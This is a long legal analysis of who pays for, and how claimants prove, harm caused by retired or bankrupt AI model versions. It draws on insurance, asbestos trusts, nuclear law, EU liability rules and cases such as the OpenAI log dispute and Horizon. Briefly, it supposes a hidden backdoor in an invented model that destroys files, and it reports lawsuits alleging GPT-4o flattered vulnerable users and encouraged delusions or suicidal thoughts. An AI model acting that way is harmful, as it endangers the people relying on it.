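*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the version of the purchase contract that the parties signed on 16 November, before the auction raised the price. It requires a court order stating that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" that took place before the sale closes. Character.ai's promises to the buyer about user consent, age checks and regulators end at closing. If the court approves that order, somebody harmed by a conversation in 2025 who discovers the injury in 2035 may have no claim against the new owner, and the old company may have no money to pay a claim.

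Courts do not always enforce such an order. General Motors sold its main business free of most old claims in 2009, and the new company recalled millions of cars in 2014 because of a faulty ignition switch. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some owners and accident victims sue the new company despite the sale order, because the old company knew or should have known about the defect and had not notified them directly. This precedent is much less useful for a hidden backdoor, because a public notice would probably be enough if V1's provider had no reason to suspect the backdoor in 2032.

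Even outside bankruptcy, a company that buys another's assets does not normally take over its debts. US courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take them over, the sale was really a merger, the buyer merely continues the old company, or the sale was meant to cheat creditors. California also makes some buyers liable if they continue the same product line and benefit from its reputation. A buyer can always become liable for its own conduct. A buyer that re-released V1 under its own name would be a manufacturer under the EU directive, but that would not help a patient who had followed the original provider's advice in 2028.

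### Who pays in the provider's place

In Claim C, the family can recover everything from V2's maker, which bears the loss if V1's provider cannot reimburse it. The patient in Claim A may be able to claim against the hospital or the provider's authorised representative, but the representative may be a small firm with few assets.

A cloud company that resold V1 is a less dependable fallback. A reseller can apparently escape liability by naming a bankrupt company, because the directive does not require the named company to be solvent.

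Article 8(5) of the directive lets EU countries use or create compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover damages, either because the liable companies "are insolvent or have ceased to exist" or because nobody can be held liable under the directive. A country could arguably use the second ground to pay the patient in Claim B, whose ten years ran out before anyone discovered the defect.

But Article 8(5) permits such schemes without requiring them, so a patient has no right to one. The European Union says they should preferably not use public money, but otherwise leaves each country to decide who pays for them and how much victims receive. Some countries already compensate people injured by medicines even if the medicine was not defective, and could use those schemes as a model. Unless governments act, two patients with the same injury could have equally valid claims against the same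 bankrupt provider and receive very different amounts.

In the United States, section 302 of Durbin and Hawley's proposed *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* could make a deployer liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. If the developer is solvent and before the court, the deployer would be dismissed from the case unless it is liable for its own conduct.

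Section 302 would help the patient in Claim A if the hospital still existed. Its main weakness is that it shifts the loss to the deployer without ensuring that the deployer can pay. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for personal or commercial purposes, which could include a doctor working alone. The deployer could seek reimbursement from the developer, but that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt.

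Still, one reasonable argument for the rule is that a hospital can choose its supplier and ask for proof of insurance, whereas the patient usually has no say. This argument is stronger for a large hospital group than for a small clinic, but neither could easily predict in 2028 which AI companies would survive until 2041. The rule would be fairer if deployers had to carry insurance for this risk.

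### What it costs to set the money aside

Suppose V1's provider knows that it will owe €200 million in 12 years. If its savings earn 3% a year, it needs to put aside about €140 million now:

€200 million ÷ 1.03¹² ≈ €140 million

If the same amount is due in 25 years, the provider needs to set aside about €96 million. The provider does not actually know how much it will owe, if anything. A young company would also struggle to lock away €140 million that it could otherwise spend on research and computers.

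A guarantor could do this more cheaply, because it pays only if the provider has failed. In this example, the chance of that within 12 years is about 39%, so the guarantor needs an average of about €54 million per provider, before its own costs and profit. The calculation works only if the guarantor covers many providers that do not all fail together, and a collapse in AI investment could bankrupt many of them at once.

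### Whether insurance would still pay

An *occurrence* policy covers injury or damage that happens during the policy year, even if the claim is made decades later, while a *claims-made* policy covers claims made during the policy year. If a provider closes in 2032 and stops buying insurance, its occurrence policies would still cover later claims for injury or damage that happened while they were in force, but its claims-made policies generally would not.

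If the patient's kidney damage in Claim A began in 2028, an occurrence policy for that year could pay in 2041. Insurers might argue about when the damage began, as they did over slow-developing asbestos diseases. No occurrence policy from 2028 would help the family in Claim C, because its files are destroyed in 2038, when the provider has been closed for six years and has no current policy. Many general liability policies also do not treat lost data as property damage.

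A claims-made policy from 2028 would not cover either claim. Insurers often use this form for professional, technology and cyber risks because their liability under old policies ends sooner. A company that closes can buy an extension for later claims, but it usually lasts only a few years, and somebody has to pay for it when the company is short of money.

Even the right kind of policy may exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes injury and property damage arising out of generative AI from a business's general liability cover, and another applies to liability for the business's products. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion that applies to almost any use or development of AI, for policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors.

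Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when AI performs badly. Such policies may suit a deployer whose chatbot starts giving wrong answers this year, but it is much less clear that they would pay in 2041 for harm caused by advice from a version retired in 2028.

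The EU directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance. National law cannot cap what a manufacturer owes a victim, so a provider's liability can exceed the limit of any policy it has. Nicolas warns that Germany's new product liability law may leave gaps in businesses' existing cover. The European Commission must report on whether product liability insurance is available, but its first report is not due until 9 December 2030.

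Compulsory insurance would stop providers from saving money by going uninsured. Germany requires drug manufacturers to arrange cover through an insurer or a bank guarantee. A similar rule for AI would need to require cover for late claims, because a provider could otherwise comply by buying a cheap one-year policy that would not pay claims made years later. If insurers refused to sell longer policies, the rule could keep small providers off the market.

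Claimants also need a way to claim on the provider's insurance. In Britain, a 2010 law lets them sue an insolvent company's insurer directly. The insurer can still rely on the policy's exclusions and limits, so a claimant should ask for the full policy rather than a certificate confirming only that it existed.

### Bonds, industry funds and state backing

A bond or bank guarantee obliges a third party to pay a fixed amount if the provider does not. It can still pay out after the provider becomes insolvent, if it lasts long enough and nobody lets it lapse. US coal companies have to provide this kind of security to cover the cost of restoring land after mining, but some states accepted large companies' own promises instead. Those promises looked much less safe when several of the companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

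An industry fund collects contributions from many companies. EU countries already have bodies that compensate people hit by uninsured or unidentified drivers, and insurers commonly fund these bodies. An AI fund could charge each provider according to its sales or the risk of its models. Careful companies would complain about paying for careless ones, but they may prefer this to unlimited liability for another firm's model. The state can promise to pay if the fund runs out of money.

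| Source of money | If the provider closed in 2032 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence insurance | Could pay Claim A from the 2028 policy | Does not cover Claim C's loss in 2038 |
| Claims-made insurance | Pays only if an extension still applies | Extensions usually end too soon |
| Bond or bank guarantee | Pays up to a fixed amount | Expensive to maintain for 25 years |
| Industry fund | Can pay even if nobody knew of the defect in 2032 | Many contributors could fail together |
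| State guarantee | Can pay when private money runs out | Taxpayers bear the loss, and providers may take less care |

An industry fund with a state guarantee looks like the best of these options for late injuries, because it does not depend on one company renewing a policy. Ordinary insurance should still pay first where it can. Collecting the contributions while versions are on sale would be sensible, since a provider that has closed can no longer pay them.

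### What asbestos trusts paid

Asbestos companies faced many future claims from people who were not yet ill. Johns-Manville, a large American manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 and put money into a trust for present and future victims. Congress wrote a similar arrangement into the Bankruptcy Code in 1994. The court appoints a representative to negotiate for future claimants before anyone knows who they are. At least 75% of the current claimants who vote must accept the plan. Future victims can then claim only from the trust, which must treat present and future claims in much the same way.

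The US Government Accountability Office counted 60 of these trusts in 2011 and found that they had paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims since 1988. But the typical trust paid only about a quarter of the value it assigned to a claim.

The Manville trust did worse. Its planners expected about 100,000 claims over its whole life, but it received more than that within a few years. It ran short of cash and suspended payments in 1990. It later reduced them to 10% of a claim's value, and in 2001 to 5%. People who claimed early therefore received far more than people who fell ill later, a disparity that a representative for future claimants was supposed to prevent.

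Without a trust, early claimants can use up the insurance one lawsuit at a time. ElevenFlo's *Asbestos Corporation Limited* describes a Canadian company that stopped mining asbestos in the 1980s. By the time it sought bankruptcy protection in the United States, it had about six employees and faced thousands of injury claims in at least 14 states, and the litigation was steadily using up its limited insurance.

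A trust would suit Claim A better than Claim C. If doctors knew by 2032 that V1's advice had damaged some patients' kidneys, experts could estimate how many more would fall ill. A court would have no obvious reason to create a trust for a backdoor that hasn't been found, because nobody could estimate the claims. The 1994 law also covers only asbestos. Courts have appointed representatives for future claimants in other bankruptcies, including that of the airbag maker Takata, but the danger was already known in those cases too.

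### How nuclear law handles late injuries

Nuclear law requires operators to secure money for compensation before an accident. The EU directive leaves nuclear accidents to international conventions, and the Paris Convention covers much of western Europe. Under its revised version, in force since 2022, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for at least €700 million even if it was not at fault, and must hold insurance or other security. People have 30 years from the accident to claim for injury or death, and generally ten years for other damage. If the operator's security is missing or insufficient, the state must pay up to the required amount.

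The state's promise matters because private insurers have been reluctant to cover injuries for as long as 30 years. No major accident has tested the revised convention, so it is unclear how well it would handle a claim for a cancer that appeared in the 29th year. Older accidents offer limited guidance. American insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, well within the cover available.

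The 2011 accident at Fukushima was far more expensive. Japan is not party to the Paris Convention, but it also required operators to hold security, set at ¥120 billion for that plant. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times that amount. The operator survived and kept paying only because the government created a body to finance it.

Nuclear law is a useful model for AI because it guarantees that someone will pay and gives victims more time to claim for injuries than for property damage. But a nuclear plant has a known operator, and a nuclear accident usually has a date. A regulator might not know that an AI model exists after another firm has fine-tuned it, and a dosing error by an AI model can harm people one at a time without anyone noticing. An AI compensation scheme would therefore have to collect money from providers in advance and let victims claim without identifying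 a single accident.

### Whether the risk of insolvency makes developers careless

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability without fault can give developers too little reason to prevent the worst harms. A company cannot lose more than it has, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one costs it nothing extra. Under a negligence rule, the company can escape liability by being careful, so it still has a reason to spend more on safety.

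Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has assets of $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose between three safety programmes. Multiplying the chance of disaster by the most the developer can lose gives its expected loss under strict liability:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost | Expected harm to everyone |
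|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m | $60m | $2bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m | $75m | $1bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m | $205m | $200m |

Under strict liability, a developer that considers only its own money chooses the basic programme. The comprehensive one would cost it an extra $190 million but reduce the expected harm by $1.8 billion.

Ramakrishnan is right that a negligence rule can encourage more care, but in this example it would not make the safest programme profitable. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million total cost of the basic programme. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would still choose the basic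 programme.

Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can argue more effectively for better testing if testing offers some protection in court. Real companies also care about their reputation and are not purely calculating. These are good reasons not to take the figures too literally, although they apply under strict liability too.

The argument is weaker for harms that appear late. A provider that expects to be gone by 2039 gains little from being able to prove in 2041 that it was careful in 2027. If a provider has a 61% chance of surviving 12 years and interest is 3%, a €200 million debt that is certain to fall due in 12 years has an expected cost to it today of only about €86 million. If the debt falls due in 25 years and the annual risk of failure stays the same, the cost drops to about €34 million. The expected cost falls in this way under either rule, even when the debt is far too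 small to bankrupt a large company on its own.

Negligence law also doesn't compensate a patient who is injured even though the provider was careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, has proposed other ways to deal with insolvency. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases that suggest a risk of disaster, so that developers pay while they still can, and developers would have to carry insurance. Ramakrishnan's published dispute with Weil is about a separate question, whether negligence can cover the decision to release a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan thinks it can, because releasing a model despite a large remaining risk may be careless.

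For late harms, securing money for claims seems more important than the choice between these rules. An insurer that expects to pay in 2041 has a reason to ask about testing in 2027, and it can still pay if the provider no longer exists. But unless the insurer can judge how careful the provider is, an insured provider has little reason to take care.

### What happens to the weights and records

Insolvency can also destroy the evidence. Storing weights and company records costs money, and the people managing the insolvency have to raise money for creditors. They may sell the files to one buyer, split them between several or stop paying for storage. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that US law lets a bankrupt company keep or transfer valuable contracts and reject burdensome ones. Rejecting a storage contract that seems useless in 2032 could destroy the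 only logs that the patient in Claim A needs in 2041.

A bankrupt company's records can survive because they are valuable for training AI. Patterson Belknap's *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies* describes Google's plan to buy the internal records of the bankrupt American carrier Spirit Airlines, including years of emails, chat messages and spreadsheets. Groups representing workers objected because the records contain personal information. Once a buyer like this has finished training on the records, it has no particular reason to keep the originals in order for future claimants.

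The pieces of an AI product may also belong to different companies. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that a bankrupt company often has the model it fine-tuned but not the original model it was built on. If V2's maker went bankrupt, whoever bought its assets might therefore get V2 without V1. In the invented case, V2's maker received a licensed copy of V1, and US law lets some licensees keep their rights when the licensor goes bankrupt. That copy could become the best surviving evidence of what V1 did. Placing another copy in escrow would be safer.

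In the Character.ai case, the main dispute over records has been about privacy. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C., oppose the sale of users' data. Of the 21 million U.S. accounts, the attorneys general say 2.1 million belong to minors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), North Carolina's attorney general says the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of chats or AI assets. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) wants the court to pause the sale until the court knows how the company built its models and whether the company had the right to use the data.

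Character.ai says adults' chat histories will move to the new owner, but accounts and data of users under 18 will not. This protects children from having a stranger buy their private conversations. But those conversations may be the best evidence that a chatbot harmed a child, and if the old company deletes them when it closes, someone who discovers the injury as an adult may have nothing to show a court. A court could instead order an independent custodian to keep the conversations sealed and release them only to the user or for a legal claim.

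Buyers may not volunteer to preserve anything. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's standard sale contract offered the assets "as is" and left out all nine conditions that 39 states and Washington, D.C., had set for the platform and its data. The court can still add conditions when it approves a sale, so a regulator who wants V1's weights and logs to survive should ask before the court gives that approval.

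Article 18 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep certain documents, including technical documentation and records of how they controlled quality, available to national authorities for ten years after release. If a provider or its authorised representative goes bankrupt or closes before the ten years are over, the country where it is based must have rules that keep the documents available.

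The rule would help an investigator learn how the provider designed and tested a system, but it has large gaps. It covers high-risk systems, so it might apply to the hospital's prescribing software but not to V1 itself. It does not require anyone to preserve the weights or patients' conversations, and it gives access to authorities, not directly to patients. Each country also decides how to carry it out. For prescribing software released in 2028, the ten years would end in 2038, a year before the patient in Claim A has any symptoms.

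## Proving what a retired version did

Even if the patient in Claim A sues V1's provider in 2041, within the time limit, and an insurer can pay, the patient still has to prove that V1 recommended a dangerous dose in 2028 and that the dose damaged the kidneys.

Ku and Siddiqui distinguish three things an investigator may want to establish about a retired model: what it answered, on what basis somebody relied on the answer, and how it would have responded to a different input. A good log shows what V1 answered. It can also preserve much of the basis for relying on that answer, such as the blood results the hospital's software sent to V1, the standing instructions and the name of the doctor who approved the prescription.

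Logs can't show how V1 would have responded to an input it never received, which the patient may need to know. If the hospital's software left out a kidney test result, the provider will say that V1 would have recommended a safe dose if it had seen it. The only direct way to check is to give V1 the missing result. Discrimination claims often depend on the same kind of test, because a rejected applicant wants to know whether the model would have accepted the same application under a different name. For these tests, the investigator needs V1 or a substitute that behaves enough like it.

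### Whether a successor can stand in

A provider's newer model, the obvious substitute for a retired version, can decide the same cases differently. Siddiqui had already run four models on the same fifty cases, asking each model to approve or decline every case. Groq, a company that hosts other developers' models, recommends OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so Ku and Siddiqui compared those two. The replacement made the opposite decision in 19 of the 50 cases, or 38%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 52%. Llama approved 23 cases, while its replacement approved only six.

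Random variation explains little of this. When the models decided the same case three times at the least random setting, the decision changed in only 2% of the combinations of model and case. But Llama could write at most 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and GPT-OSS 900, and only GPT-OSS had a reasoning setting. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from these settings. Still, it shows that a recommended replacement may decide a case differently from the old model.

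In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) found a bias that carries over from one model to the next. Facchini asked models from five providers whether to invest in an invented startup and how much, changing only the founder's name and university. Across 248,400 requests over thirteen months, the models favoured founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua over founders from less prestigious universities in all sixteen test runs. The preference also held in 33 of 36 combinations of six models and six business ideas. Facchini argues that such a bias belongs to a whole class of models that learn from similar data, so it outlasts any one version.

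The size and form of the bias carried over less well. Among the startups it funded, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave founders from the elite universities about €30,000 more on average, and it funded them 7 percentage points more often. Its successor gave the elite founders it funded only about €9,000 more, but funded them 33 points more often. An investigator who tested the successor and looked only at the amounts would have concluded the bias was small.

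Facchini tested the two DeepSeek models a year apart, so something other than the change of model may have contributed to the difference between them. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day, and they also differed in their overall pattern of bias, although the difference in university preference was too uncertain to count as evidence on its own.

Keeping the same model name doesn't guarantee the same behavior either. Facchini sent identical prompts to one dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later. The university preference shrank by about a fifth, and a preference for French names over white American ones disappeared. Taken together, the nine measured effects changed more than chance would easily explain, but none passed the strictest test individually. The 2025 records do not show which model the server reported using, so Facchini could not tell whether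 OpenAI had changed the model or only the service around it.

Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An expert who requests the old model by name today will therefore test the new one. Google disclosed the switch in its changelog, but nothing in the model's answers reveals it.

These results suggest that later models have limited use as evidence in court. A later model's answer is poor evidence of the dose that V1 gave one patient. But if several of the provider's later models overdose the same kind of patient, it becomes more believable that V1 did too. A later model that gets the dose right helps the provider less, because the provider may have fixed the fault since V1.

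### What the original weights can prove

V1 is easiest to test while its service is still running. Even a claimant who suspects a problem in time may have to hurry. Facchini found that OpenAI and Mistral each gave about three months' notice before retiring a model, though their own policies promised six. The patient in Claim A has no symptoms until eleven years after V1's retirement, so an expert would need the stored weights to test it.

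Even those may not reproduce the 2028 answer exactly. A language model produces text one token at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the service usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. An engineer can turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the service always pick the token with the highest score. But the scores themselves can vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one is picked, and all the text after it may change too.

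In 2025, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. After they rewrote the model's calculations so that other requests no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. It is therefore possible to reproduce V1's answers exactly, but only if the provider ran V1 that way in 2028 and someone can rebuild the same setup.

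The weights are also only part of the system the patient used. The hospital's standing instructions, any documents its software looked up and the provider's filters all affected the answer. Facchini notes that Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. Even with an exact copy of those weights, an expert could get an answer no user would have seen in June.

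A rerun shows what V1 tended to do. If V1 recommends the excessive dose in 95 of 100 runs with the patient's data, a court can reasonably infer that it did so in 2028, even without a log. Rare errors are much harder to prove. If V1 makes the mistake once in every 1,000 runs, an expert who tries 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 3,000 runs to cut that chance to 5%. Even reproducing the error would show only that it was possible, so the patient would still need the log or the prescription to prove that it happened.

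V1's explanation of its answer would not help much. In Ku and Siddiqui's data from two Llama models, the written reasons changed between repetitions in 38 of 100 combinations of model and case, even though the decision stayed the same. A reason V1 wrote in 2028 is evidence of what it told the doctor, but poor evidence of what produced the dose.

### Disclosure and presumptions under the EU directive

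The EU's new product liability directive gives claimants some help with these problems. Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The patient in Claim A might present the prescription, the hospital's record that it used V1, and a specialist's opinion that the dose explains the kidney damage.

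The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by letting only an independent expert see the weights. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. Defendants can ask claimants for evidence too, so the provider might request the patient's medical history.

It is less clear whether a court could make the provider run V1 on new inputs. According to the directive's recitals, disclosure can include documents that a defendant has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. Running a model to see how it would have answered another question goes further. The patient would be safer asking for the weights and having an expert run the tests.

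Article 10 then lets the court presume a defect, a causal link or both in certain situations:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Claim A, if the provider has V1 in 2041 but refuses access |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Possible in Claim A if such a rule covered V1 |
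| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use | Defect | Claim C against V2's maker, because V2 destroyed the files |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Claim A, once the patient has proved the dosing fault |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Claim A, if disclosure produces too little |

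The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A slightly excessive dose is not an obvious malfunction, so the patient in Claim A would probably rely on the last row. The recitals give machine learning as an example of the technical complexity that can make proof excessively difficult, and they say a claimant shouldn't have to explain how an AI system works internally. But the patient must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. Many people develop kidney disease without taking a wrong dose, so a diagnosis alone would not be enough.

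None of this helps the company in Claim D, because the directive does not cover its loss, or the patient in Claim B, who probably has only a negligence claim left. The withdrawn second directive would have added disclosure duties and a presumption for fault-based claims.

#### Evidence that the provider deleted before any claim

If the provider lawfully deletes its logs in 2030 and V1's weights in 2037, following a written schedule, has it "failed to disclose" them when the patient sues in 2041?

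The wording favours the provider because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and in 2041 the provider has nothing to hand over. Privacy law can also require a company to delete personal data it no longer needs, so it would be odd to treat compliance with one law as a breach of another.

The patient could reply that the directive is meant to make up for the manufacturer's advantage in information, and that a provider should not benefit from destroying the evidence first. This is a good criticism of the rule, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "at its disposal". No court has yet decided the point, but a court will probably not presume a defect just because the provider lawfully deleted evidence before it had reason to expect a claim.

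The patient can still use the presumption for excessive difficulty, even if the defendant did nothing wrong. The loss of V1 would itself be one reason proof is so hard. But without the weights and logs, the patient has to show likelihood from what remains, perhaps a copy held by another firm, complaints from other hospitals or tests on later models. Deletion can therefore defeat a claim even under a rule that seems to allow for missing evidence.

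Losing access to the retired version can also hurt the provider. For instance, a provider will struggle to prove the development-risk defence for a model it can no longer examine. If the patient obtains a presumption, the provider cannot run V1 to rebut it.

The answer may change if the provider had a warning. If three hospitals reported excessive doses in 2031 and the provider deleted V1's test results in 2032, a court could apply national rules on obstructing evidence. German courts, for instance, can draw conclusions against a party that culpably destroyed evidence it should have known another party would need. The patient's argument would be stronger still if a statute required the provider to keep those results. For the presumption based on safety rules, the recitals give the related example of a product that lacks a logging function the law requires, but they do not extend it to a product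 whose logs were later deleted.

### When American courts punish the loss of evidence

US federal courts, by contrast, first ask whether the party had a duty to keep the evidence. That duty normally begins once a lawsuit is under way or reasonably foreseeable. From then on, a company must suspend routine deletion of relevant material, as a New York federal court explained in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003).

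Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic evidence is lost because a party did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nothing can replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order whatever is needed to repair that harm, such as preventing the party from relying on a one-sided sample. The court can tell the jury to assume that the lost material was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it, only if it finds that the party *intended* to deprive its opponent of the evidence. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court for New York confirmed that even gross negligence does not meet this test.

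A provider that deleted V1's logs in 2030, when it had no reason to expect a complaint, would therefore face no sanction under the American rule. That makes the rule harsher on late claimants than the EU directive, which includes a presumption that does not require misconduct. The American rule works best for people who know early that they may sue, and a person who has not yet discovered an injury cannot warn anyone to keep the evidence.

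### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The largest dispute over AI logs shows that a claimant can achieve a lot by asking early, though much can still go wrong. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers later joined. They wanted records of ChatGPT's past conversations so they could find out how often it had reproduced their articles.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, directed OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law called for their deletion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. OpenAI objected that the order invaded the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case. In October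 the court lifted most of the requirement for new conversations, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

The parties then fought over a sample of 20 million conversations. According to the publishers' later motion for sanctions, OpenAI first delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang said made it unusable. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected texts. Testing today's ChatGPT would not have shown the publishers how it behaved before the filter.

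Wang also found that OpenAI's designated witness had not prepared properly, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), but put off deciding on sanctions. In July 2026 the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), filed a fuller motion. They allege that OpenAI:

- deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations after the lawsuit began, some of them in breach of the May 2025 order;
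- compressed tens of billions more, which made them unsearchable;
- destroyed nearly all logs from its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models;
- had to replace more than a million conversations in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals.

They also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for their articles, even though it had tools that could. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that the logs would have shown substantial copying.

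OpenAI denies misconduct. In August it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also described its conduct as routine for heavily contested litigation (Mealey’s, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

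The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists the year's main filings from the company's side and mentions no ruling. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the main copyright question was still undecided on 2 November.

The patient in Claim A could not copy the publishers' approach, because the patient needs one particular conversation. The publishers want to know how often ChatGPT did something, so an anonymous sample can be enough for them. If a provider had ten billion conversations and kept 20 million at random, the right one would have a one in 500 chance of being kept, and even then, removing the names could make it impossible to find. The allegation about API logs also matters more to a patient than the one about ChatGPT,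 because a hospital's prescribing software would normally reach a hosted model through an API. If the provider has deleted those logs, the hospital's own copy may be the only one.

### The GPT-4o cases

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT while lawsuits over the model were pending. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove the model on 13 February, Harrison Dupré (2026) counted nearly a dozen suits in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*. The claimants say GPT-4o flattered vulnerable users and encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts. In several of the suits, they accuse OpenAI of causing a death. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

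There seems to be no public report that any of these claimants asked a court to keep GPT-4o running or give their experts access to it. They may not have needed to at first, because some of the complaints quote the conversations at length, and there may be little dispute about what the model wrote. A model can also remain available elsewhere after it is removed from ChatGPT. GPT-4.1 was removed on the same day as GPT-4o, but Facchini could still test a dated version of it through the API in October.

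An API version differs somewhat from what ChatGPT users had, because ChatGPT adds its own standing instructions, filters and memories of earlier conversations. The difference could matter if a case depends on whether another safeguard would have changed the outcome. To test that, an expert would want to replay a conversation with the safeguard in place, using the same model and surrounding service. A family that expects this argument should ask OpenAI for both the model and the service before it switches off the remaining access, and ask it to preserve the weights.

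A successor may be more useful here than in Claim A, because the families do not need GPT-5 to behave like GPT-4o. They can point to any safer behaviour in GPT-5 as evidence that a safer design was possible, though they would have to show that it was already possible when GPT-4o was in use. Federal courts generally do not let claimants use later safety improvements to prove that the earlier product was defective. California, where a judge is handling many of the GPT-4o cases together, has allowed such evidence since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) in claims that do not depend on fault.

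### How old error records decided the Horizon case

A British case shows that claimants can win a software dispute many years later without running the old software, if somebody kept a record of its faults. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu now runs, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office made the subpostmasters who ran the branches pay the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of them. Many insisted that the software was wrong, but they could see only their own branch's figures.

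In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants challenged Horizon's reliability in the High Court in London. Fujitsu's support staff had kept a Known Error Log, which described faults and how to deal with them, and more than 200,000 tickets about individual incidents. The Post Office resisted disclosing the log, and thousands of older versions of its entries emerged only after the hearings. Experts for both sides used these records to examine 29 suspected bugs. One had affected branches from 2000 until Fujitsu fixed it in 2006.

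Mr Justice Fraser ruled in December 2019 that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 had not been "remotely robust". He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". A few days earlier, the Post Office had agreed to pay £57.75 million to settle the case. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems.

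The error records were so valuable partly because English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise, which works against claimants. A subpostmaster on trial in 2005 had to raise doubts about Horizon without seeing the tickets in which Fujitsu's engineers described its faults.

Claimants against an AI provider may find fewer such records. Horizon's bugs often left two sets of figures that did not match, which gave an engineer something to investigate. V1 gives a slightly excessive dose in the same confident wording as a correct one, with no error message. A ticket would exist only if a pharmacist or doctor noticed the dose and complained, or if the provider's tests caught the fault. One complaint from 2028 about the same dosing error could help the patient's case in 2041 more than any test on a newer model.

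## Deciding whether to keep or delete the weights

An expert in 2041 can test V1 itself only if somebody kept its weights after July 2028. When the provider retires V1, it can keep a copy running for a restricted group of users, store the weights offline, delete them after recording a final set of tests, or place them in *escrow* with an independent holder, who releases them on agreed conditions.

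| Option | Cost | Security risk | Value as evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
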